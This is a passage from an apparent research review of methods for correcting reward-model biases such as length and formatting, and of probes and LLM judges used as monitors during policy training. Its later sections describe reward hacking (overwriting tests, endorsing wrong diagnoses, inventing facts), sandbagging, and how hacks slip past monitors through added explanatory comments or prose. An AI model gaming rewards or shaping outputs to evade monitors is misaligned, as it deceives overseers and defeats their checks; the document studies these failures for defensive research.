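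In the formatting test, an answer in bold or in list form was falsely labelled as better than the same answer in plain text in about 2% of the training pairs. This was enough to make an ordinary reward model prefer the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. It also improved accuracy in three of RewardBench's four categories but lowered it from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

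Li and colleagues can target two features at once by adding a second classifier, but this weakens each correction. With 40% of pairs altered, correcting only for the flattering phrase raised accuracy on flattering wrong answers from 82.6% to 88.6%, while correcting for both the phrase and length raised it only to 84.4%. The correlation with length fell from 0.48 for the ordinary model to 0.42 after correcting for length alone, and to 0.44 after correcting for both. Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using DIR's rewards, and with DPO, using a version of the penalty. In both cases, the policies wrote somewhat shorter answers and scored higher on average across nine benchmarks.

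### When a method can do without the feature's name

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, studied when data contain enough information to separate wanted from unwanted properties of a text. They assume that hidden factors generate the text and that some of them depend on an unwanted feature such as length. If the developer can measure that feature, two different values of it can be enough to recover the factors that don't depend on it, provided that changing the feature has a rich enough effect on the factors that do.

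If the developer can't measure or name the feature, Ng and colleagues rely on disagreement between annotators. If each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors, and different annotators use different sets, a method can recover the factors that all the annotators share. The shared factors match the wanted ones only if every annotator cares about all the wanted factors and no unwanted factor influences everyone. If all annotators favour long answers, length will be among the shared factors. Invariant risk minimization fails in the same way when every environment has the same bias.

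### Splitting the representation in two

Yang and colleagues built a reward model, CausalRM, without naming a feature to ignore or comparing annotators. A language model computes an internal representation $h$ of a prompt and answer, and an encoder turns $h$ into two lists of numbers, a "causal" list $z^c$ of length 128 and a "non-causal" list $z^{nc}$ of length 512. The reward is a linear function of $z^c$ only. They hope that $z^c$ will contain what makes an answer good and that $z^{nc}$ will contain everything else, including length and style.

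Training combines several terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 - \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual ranking loss for rewards computed from $z^c$.
- The two KL terms put a price on information. For each number in $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$, the encoder outputs a bell curve and draws a value from it. The penalty grows as the curve departs from a standard one that is the same for every answer.
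- $\hat h$ is a reconstruction of $h$ from both parts together. Without this term, the encoder could simply throw information away and leave one part empty.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary that tries to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make that prediction fail.

This adversary is trained to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$, the part that the reward ignores, whereas the adversaries in earlier sections were trained to predict the unwanted feature. If this adversary fails, $z^{nc}$ doesn't help predict preferences, but the score may still depend on length.

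The objective could even push length the wrong way, into $z^c$, where the reward layer can use it. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. If the encoder stores length in $z^{nc}$, the adversary can use it to predict preferences, and gradient reversal penalises the encoder for this. The reconstruction term still requires length to be stored somewhere, and $z^c$ is the only other place. The ranking loss also favours storing length in $z^c$, because length helps predict the labels. Only the penalty on information in $z^c$ works against this, and the improvement in predicting the labels may outweigh it.

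Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that a model can recover the causal factors if it has data from environments in which the unwanted factors vary enough, and if the learned representation is the same in all of them. The training objective contains no term that compares environments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model recovers the causal factors.

In the tests, though, the model did become less sensitive to both features that Yang and colleagues examined. For length, they grouped correct solutions to maths problems by length and calculated the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the discrepancy penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, although the latter two methods were set up to target length. Without the adversary, CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13. This is a weak test of the danger described above, because the preference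 labels recorded which solution was correct, so annotators' liking for long answers played no part, and the other reward models mostly penalised long solutions.

The sycophancy test is more relevant, because the unwanted feature strongly predicted the labels. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did this independently, then whenever only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. By the formula for a list bonus given earlier, that would justify a bonus of 2.8 for the phrase, compared with 0.64 for lists in real preference data. (The phrase is a stock opening and doesn't agree with the user about anything, so this tests sensitivity to phrasing more than sycophancy.)

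At test time, they added the phrase to 30% of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with training on unaltered data. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, against 67.1% for the discrepancy penalty and 66.7% for ODIN.

It isn't clear which part of CausalRM is responsible for its results. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy in this test by 3.3 points, and removing the penalty on information in $z^{nc}$ lowered it by 6.7. Removing the penalty on information in $z^c$, the only term that should discourage the reward from using the phrase, lowered it by only 0.5 points, though it lowered accuracy on other datasets by 4.1. These results suggest that the combination works in practice, but not for the reason its causal description implies.

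A reward model can become insensitive to length by becoming insensitive to everything, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether CausalRM still responds to errors. They replaced the final answer in correct maths solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM lowered its reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. When they trained policies with PPO, the one trained on CausalRM's rewards solved more maths problems than those trained on the alternatives.

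### Training on matched pairs

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, also avoids listing the unwanted features. A language model instead lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For instance, it might insert a factual error into a good explanation of why the sky is blue. The ordinary ranking loss trains the reward model to rank the original above the damaged version.

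These pairs teach the reward model what to respond to, but rewriting an answer often changes its length or style too. If improved answers were usually longer, the pairs could strengthen a length bias. Srivastava and colleagues therefore add pairs that must tie. They place two existing answers under an unrelated question, so that both explanations of the blue sky might appear as answers to a question about baking bread. Neither is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for such a pair is

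$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which has its minimum of 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$ and rises to 1.13 at $\Delta = 2$. A reward model that gives longer answers a bonus whatever the question will have a higher loss on these pairs. Nobody has to identify length as the cause.

But a reward model could fit the ties and still be biased toward length. It could ignore length when an answer is off-topic and reward length when the answer is relevant. A policy's answers are nearly always relevant, so the bias would still affect their rewards.

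Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between on-topic answers. In one version, they had the language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one but keep its original style. These ties address the problem more directly, but they work only if the rewritten answer is as good as the chosen one. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, while the version with matched content did best on reWordBench, which alters test cases in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

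With unrelated-question ties, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, and from 79.1% to 85.5% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. The first model also outperformed both alternatives on 21 of the 23 alterations in reWordBench. One alternative was RRM, an earlier method that also pairs answers with the wrong questions. RRM did better than Crome in one category of difficult chat questions when both were Bradley–Terry models.

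Crome depends on the language model that writes the pairs, because that model's output determines what counts as quality. Projection after training also uses matched answers, but the developer chooses which feature should differ. If Crome's writing model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the ranked pairs will train the reward model to favour confidence. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the writing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the gain on RewardBench fell from 6.6 points to 4.5.

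Their theoretical result shows that, in an idealised case, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of unwanted features, so having many unknown ones does little harm. But the result assumes that changing a quality of the answer never changes an unwanted feature. This assumption often fails, which is part of the reason for including tied pairs with unrelated questions.

Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished answers, and didn't train a policy against Crome. When each model chose from 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%.

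### How the methods compare

These results don't reliably rank the methods, because each comparison comes from researchers whose own method performed best, and they measured length bias in different ways. The table lists what each method requires and how its developers tested it. Best-of-N sampling and DPO put less optimization pressure on a reward model than PPO does, because the policy doesn't keep adapting to its scores.

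| Method | Researchers | Is the feature named? | Dependence it targets | Evidence beyond reward-model benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Chen and colleagues | Yes, with a value for every answer | Linear | PPO and ReMax |
| Bias fitting | Zhao and colleagues | Yes, with a value for every answer | Any curve in the average reward | Best-of-8 and DPO |
| Discrepancy penalty | Wang and colleagues | Yes, with a bin for every answer | Any difference between bins | Policies trained on the corrected rewards |
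| DIR | Li and colleagues | Yes, with a label for every pair | Any dependence on the label | PPO and DPO |
| CausalRM | Yang and colleagues | No | No specific feature | PPO |
| Crome | Srivastava and colleagues | No, but a language model lists the wanted qualities | Whatever differs within the tied pairs | Best-of-N only |

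## What happens when a policy is optimised against a corrected reward model

Most of these researchers measured their reward model's remaining bias on a fixed set of answers. A policy trained on the corrected reward will write different answers, and may still earn reward through other features. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, is named for corrections that remove one bias but leave the policy exploiting another, with no gain in true quality.

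### Estimating and subtracting a bias

Their analysis starts with corrections that estimate how much a reward depends on a feature and subtract that amount. Let $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$ be a list of features, such as length and stated confidence, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward model's score. The *linear reliance* of the reward on the features is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\,\tilde r],$$

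where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}$ is an average over the audit distribution. These are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the score from all the features together, so $g_i$ is roughly the extra reward for one more unit of feature $i$ when the others stay fixed. The correction for feature $i$ is

$$M_i(\tilde r) = \tilde r - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

On the audit data, this makes the reliance on feature $i$ exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a developer who checks feature $i$ on the same data will always find that the correction worked.

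The policy responds to the reward in a different way. With the usual penalty for drifting from a starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. The policy's answers after training may have quite different features from the answers in the audit data.

If the reward isn't linear in length, the estimate of $g_i$ depends on which answers the developer used to fit it. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward contains both length and its square. The estimated reliance on length is 1.0 when fitted on answers of typical length, but −1.4 when fitted on answers that average 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Subtracting this negative estimate adds a bonus for length.

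### Why removing a length bonus can raise confidence

Substitution can also happen when the reward is exactly linear and the estimate is right for every dataset. Suppose the length, stated confidence and accuracy of the starting policy's answers are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer answers contain more hedging, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. Longer answers are also somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.4), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. True quality depends only on accuracy, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three.

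In this setting, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the averages after training are:

| | Original reward | Reward with the length term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.4 | 1.0 |

In this example, confidence rises because the policy is no longer rewarded for length, which had offset the reward for confidence by favouring answers that hedge. The reward for confidence itself is the same in both columns, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as moving from length to confidence. Accuracy falls because longer answers were more accurate and the policy now has less reason to write them.

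In general, removing a bonus of $a$ per unit of length changes average confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers. If $\rho$ is positive, confidence falls along with length.

A negative correlation is plausible for real models, since language models often hedge and elaborate when unsure. Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for model and post, replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than other replies. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement with users. But the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the posts had no reliable association with reply length.

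### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward. The classification depends on how the two policies differ in true quality and in the average of each unwanted feature that the correction did not target.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
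|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The example with length and confidence shows a harmful substitution. *Overcorrection* can mean that the correction was too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or that it removed something useful. A developer can tell these cases apart by subtracting only a fraction of $g_i\phi_i$ and checking whether any fraction improves on the original reward.

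A weakness of this scheme is that any change in another unwanted feature counts against the correction, even if the change is an improvement. If long answers also tend to be flattering, removing the length bonus reduces both length and flattery, but under this scheme the result is a contaminated success at best.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution during policy training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the earlier projection tests. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sampled four answers to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each answer's score, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each value of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and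 8).

Factual accuracy was tested on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each question, the model was asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was used to check general ability.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
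| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. At $\lambda=8$, the changes in confidence, TriviaQA accuracy and AUROC were statistically significant. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user asked whether it was sure, showed no clear trend.

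The result fits the definition of harmful substitution, but the shift towards confidence is small. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43, and 15 of the extra 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues infer that the policy became more confident because the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, but they didn't test this directly. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

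The penalty was not an estimate of the reward model's length bias, either. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training capped answers at 256 tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 4 more than cancelled that growth, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect. The clear harm appeared at $\lambda=8$, where answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an excessive penalty than about a well-estimated correction.

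The reward model had other biases to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a separate audit of 17 candidate features, which found that this reward model rewarded 10 that a language-model judge rated unfavourably. They included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with the same type of penalty, in which policies trained with PPO still got worse late in training and became over-cautious in refusing requests.

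Length penalties are not always so damaging. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author penalised the length of two models' written reasoning while training them on maths. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning. The models' reasoning became more faithful on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. Maths answers are easy to check, so a policy may have less opportunity to replace long answers with confident wrong ones.

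### What a fixed dataset cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric calculated from an audit dataset can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the dataset includes every answer's features, true quality, and scores before and after the correction.

Their proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit data but have different outcomes. In each case, the original reward is length plus confidence plus accuracy, the correction removes length, and the three features are uncorrelated in the audit data. Only the starting policy differs. With $\beta=1$, the rule from the worked example gives:

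| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the two middle cases. The argument works with either sign.)

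The correlations in the table are for the starting policy's answers, which are not in the audit data. Every audit score is therefore the same in all four cases, even though the same corrected reward model improves two policies and harms the other two. Physicists had a similar problem when the match between two simulators did not reveal a classifier's error on a third.

Benchmarks are still useful as a rough guide. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. It also cites a comparison of four reward models in which the one with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy, though the four policies' average scores were all within 1.2 points.

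The theorem also relies on the audit data coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. A developer who audits the starting policy's answers and knows $\beta$ can weight each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers the starting policy rarely writes. If a type of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

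Corrections usually also change the spread of the rewards, and benchmarks that only count correct rankings don't measure the effect this has on the policy. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. In the four cases above, the standard deviation on the audit data falls from 1.73 to 1.41, so the drift penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward.

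According to a companion theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the answers of policies trained on the original and corrected rewards. This works because the outcome depends only on average quality and average features, which the developer can calculate from those answers. In practice, the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. The developer needs the true quality of the policies' answers, which developers usually have to estimate, and a list of all the unwanted features.

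A policy can still exploit a feature that isn't on the list. Changes can also cancel out in the averages, for example if half the answers become much more confident and the other half much less. The scheme also doesn't count a shift towards a feature with some real value, such as length, so it can miss some substitutions.

Automated searches can extend the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores one reward model gave to 50 pairs of answers, and identified six biases that a policy might exploit. Fine-tuning reward models on data built from such biases made them more robust on benchmarks of reward hacking and judge bias. But the first theorem implies that those benchmark scores can't show how a policy would respond to training against the fine-tuned models.

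### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections. The first, which Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop, uses a projection to remove a length direction from a reward model's activations. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), changes only the scores the reward model outputs.

Post-hoc calibration estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. To estimate the average at 300 characters, for example, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* takes the answers closest to that length, up to a fixed fraction of the dataset, and fits a straight line to their rewards, giving more weight to the nearest answers. The line's value at 300 characters is the estimate. A robust version of the fit limits the influence of outliers. The method assumes that average true quality doesn't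 depend on length and that the bias changes slowly as length increases.

The re-test used best-of-64 sampling from a small language model on general requests from AlpacaEval and maths problems from GSM8K. Calibration appeared to work on AlpacaEval, where the average absolute correlation between reward and length, measured across all answers to all questions, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-64 sampling compares only answers to the same question. The table shows the average correlation within each question's answers, and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original model's, adjusted for length.

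| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
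| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration gave all four newer models a bias towards shorter answers on AlpacaEval. Like ODIN's penalty, calibration pools answers to different questions, which can create a length bias within each question. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.008 per word. Subtracting that line makes the shorter answer to each question score 0.8 higher than the longer one.

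On the maths problems, calibration had the opposite effect and biased all four newer models towards longer answers. The accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and changed little for the others.

The correlation within questions is closer to what selection responds to, but it did not predict quality well here either. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest length bias in the table and still won slightly more than half its comparisons. Projection almost eliminated AllenAI-Llama-8B's length bias, but that model then had the lowest win rate. Most win rates were close to 50%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other unwanted features in these tests, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

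They used the same untuned calibration strength for every reward model, and best-of-64 sampling is a crude stand-in for training. They say Huang and colleagues reported better results from training policies. Policies trained with DPO on calibrated rewards had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher than policies trained on the original rewards.

### Evidence from 30 published corrections

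Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a success as they define it. They sorted the works into three groups:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, calibration and projection, the evidence is the re-test above.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other unwanted features to rule out substitution. ODIN, bias fitting, the discrepancy penalty and Crome are in this group.
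- Thirteen had no measurement that isolated the correction's effect on a policy's quality. DIR is in this group.

No work in the survey measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, so the policies in the twelve works that appeared successful may have become overconfident, or they may not have changed in any harmful way.

A developer could reply that this standard is too strict, because the practical choice is between a corrected reward model and an uncorrected one, and even a contaminated success produces a better policy. Some of the reported gains are large. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) trained a reward model on extra pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity. According to the survey, a policy trained with PPO on its rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% with the original reward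 model, and wrote shorter answers.

Corrections that still reward length where it is useful may also do better than those that remove its influence entirely. The survey describes a comparison on one dataset in which balancing the training data by length made the policy worse, winning 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and losing 45%. A policy trained with a method that let the value of length depend on the prompt won 37% and lost 28%, and still gave shorter answers.

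This reply is persuasive on measured quality, since more of the surveyed works report that the policy improved than that it got worse. But independent tests have been less favourable than the developers' own. In one re-implementation, ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, although it wrote shorter answers.

Whether a developer detects the harm also depends on the quality measure. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who tested the policies only on MMLU would have seen no harm, because the 15-point loss appeared only on TriviaQA. A judge with the reward model's bias toward confident answers could even show an improvement.

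The problem also occurs with broader corrections. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained policies with PPO on three reward models designed to resist reward hacking: InfoRM, RRM and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. The share of biased answers rose during training with all three. InfoRM and RRM limited the increase, with the share peaking at 59% and 67% respectively, but did not substantially improve the quality of the answers. In this case the original bias remained because all three reward models still scored biased answers higher.

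### What to report about a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a correction do the following:

- Optimise a policy against the reward model before and after the correction, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run.
- Report the change in quality, as rated by a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.
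- Repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting policies, since the outcome can depend on the policy.
- Estimate the correction on more than one dataset, for example one with human labels and one with labels from a language model.
- Measure any remaining bias among answers to the same question, and report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after.
- If quality falls, test weaker versions of the correction.

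Best-of-N sampling takes less compute than training a policy against the reward model, but it is a weaker test. Even a correction that passes every test supports only the limited claim that Lamparth and colleagues word as "no substitution within the measured panel".

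## Monitors that must hold up while a policy learns

A monitor whose score is used as a penalty in training faces the same optimization pressure as a reward model. Most research on monitors uses fixed data and has found that many rely on features a policy could change. But a few experiments in 2026 trained a policy against the monitor.

Some of these monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. The others are *LLM judges*, language models that read the policy's text and judge it against written rules.

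### What probes and judges respond to

Developers like probes because activations might reveal misbehaviour that isn't visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested this for sycophancy, bias and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a task). In such tests the text often contains evidence of the behaviour, because the system prompt asks for it or the model's written reasoning mentions it. Removing those tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave this way without mentioning it. On those models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

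An AUROC of 0.51 is close to guessing, so the sandbagging probe had mostly been detecting talk of sandbagging. Such talk is informative when it's present, but a policy can stop mentioning what it does, so this is a feature it can manipulate, much like comments in code.

Lie detectors have a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on data where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one dataset, the instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, but the right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions therefore rates the wrong answer as more truthful. In another dataset, the false answer is the one the model would be more likely to write. In the third, it is the one believed by a character the model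 is playing. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

The researchers' own probe passed all three. They trained it on simple facts and added examples where the answer conflicts with the instructions, so the decorrelation came from the training data.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead restricted which parts of the activations a probe could use. They trained a deception probe on role-played scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. They found the 100 directions along which the activations varied most. For each direction, a language model described the contrast between the examples at either end and rated how well that contrast would carry over to new settings. The researchers kept the 19 directions that got the top rating in both rating rounds, then trained a new probe on those alone.

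| Unseen task | AUROC with the full activations | AUROC with the 19 selected directions | AUROC with directions chosen using labels from the unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third task the original probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The directions the original probe weighted most heavily were generally not the ones that transferred. Selection doesn't require the developer to name an unwanted feature, but it can miss a lot, as the sandbagging result shows. A probe trained directly on sandbagging data reached 0.869, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect it. These results all come from one layer of one small model.

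Google DeepMind has deployed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Changing how the probe combines scores from different tokens and training on more varied data both helped, and passing uncertain cases to a language model helped further. The combined system used the language model on fewer than 10% of prompts and missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. None of these changes significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the probe, though these attackers were not policies in training.

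LLM judges can also respond to the wording of their rules. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges the same transcripts with differently worded rules that three annotators had certified as equivalent in meaning. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input is identical, so they subtracted that baseline rate. Moving the exceptions to the front of the rules changed an extra 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, and restructuring sentences changed an extra 10.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. Averaged over all the equivalent rewrites, the excess was 1.1% to 7.6% for four small judges. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, had no excess.

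The judges' verdicts did depend on the rules. When the researchers made the rules more lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A policy can't reword its judge's rules, so it can't exploit this sensitivity directly. But a developer who measures a judge's accuracy with one version of the rules may get a different figure with another.

### Training a policy against a monitor

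In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well monitors hold up while a policy learns. They built three environments that allow *reward hacking*, earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. In the first, the policy writes code and can overwrite the tests that check it. In the second, it answers medical questions and can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it writes biographies and can invent facts to score higher for detail.

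The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that answered without written reasoning. Wong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, the same method as in the length-penalty experiment, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. One monitor was a probe they trained on related data from outside the environment. The other was an LLM judge based on the much larger Qwen3 235B. In the basic set-up, each flagged answer received a penalty.

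In the coding environment, most runs learned to hack despite the penalty. The resulting policies also solved fewer problems honestly than policies trained in an environment without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with simulated ones. A simulated monitor takes the true label, hack or no hack, and randomly flips it in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real monitors at preventing hacking and preserving honest performance, even though the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training.

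The rewards help to explain this. In the coding environment, passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 3. If the monitor catches a hack with probability $c$, a successful hack earns $3.5 - 3c$ on average. Around the time that hacking began to rise sharply, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it earned about 1.55 minus the average penalty for false alarms.

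Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. Suppose a second monitor also catches 90% of hacks overall and flags 10% of honest attempts, but it catches 95% of hacks without an explanatory comment and 20% of hacks with one. At first, one hack in 15 has such a comment.

| Monitor | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
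|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Errors tied to comments, before the policy adapts | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Errors tied to comments, once every hack has a comment | 2.90 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The first two monitors look equally good on the audit data. With the first, every hack has the same 10% chance of passing, so the policy can't improve a hack's chances by changing it. With the second, hacks with a comment get more reward than hacks without one, and training makes commented hacks more common until hacking gets more reward than honest work.

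The last row shows that random errors alone don't make a monitor good enough to deter hacking. By this arithmetic, a policy still gains by hacking against a 70% accurate monitor, and the break-even accuracy is about 83%. Since such a monitor did as well as the real ones, the result is mainly evidence of how much the real ones deteriorated.

More generally, if $c(x)$ is the chance that the monitor catches a hack with features $x$, the policy moves towards features where $c(x)$ is lowest. The average of $c(x)$ over the audit data matters much less. The simulated monitor's errors are random, so $c(x)$ is the same for all $x$. This makes the simulated monitor an ideal case of decorrelation from all features, not just comments.

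No developer can build that monitor, because the simulation starts from the true label. Adding random errors to a real monitor doesn't have the same effect. If a developer reverses 10% of the second monitor's verdicts at random, its catch rates become 86% without a comment and 26% with one, so the policy can still learn almost the same pattern.

### What the policy learned

Wong and colleagues investigated how policies got past the judge by having a language model list properties of the answers and checking which ones correlated with the judge's errors. Hacks with more explanatory text were slightly more likely to pass, and such text became more common. Prose made up 22% of the average hacked answer in runs with the judge, compared with 10% in unmonitored runs.

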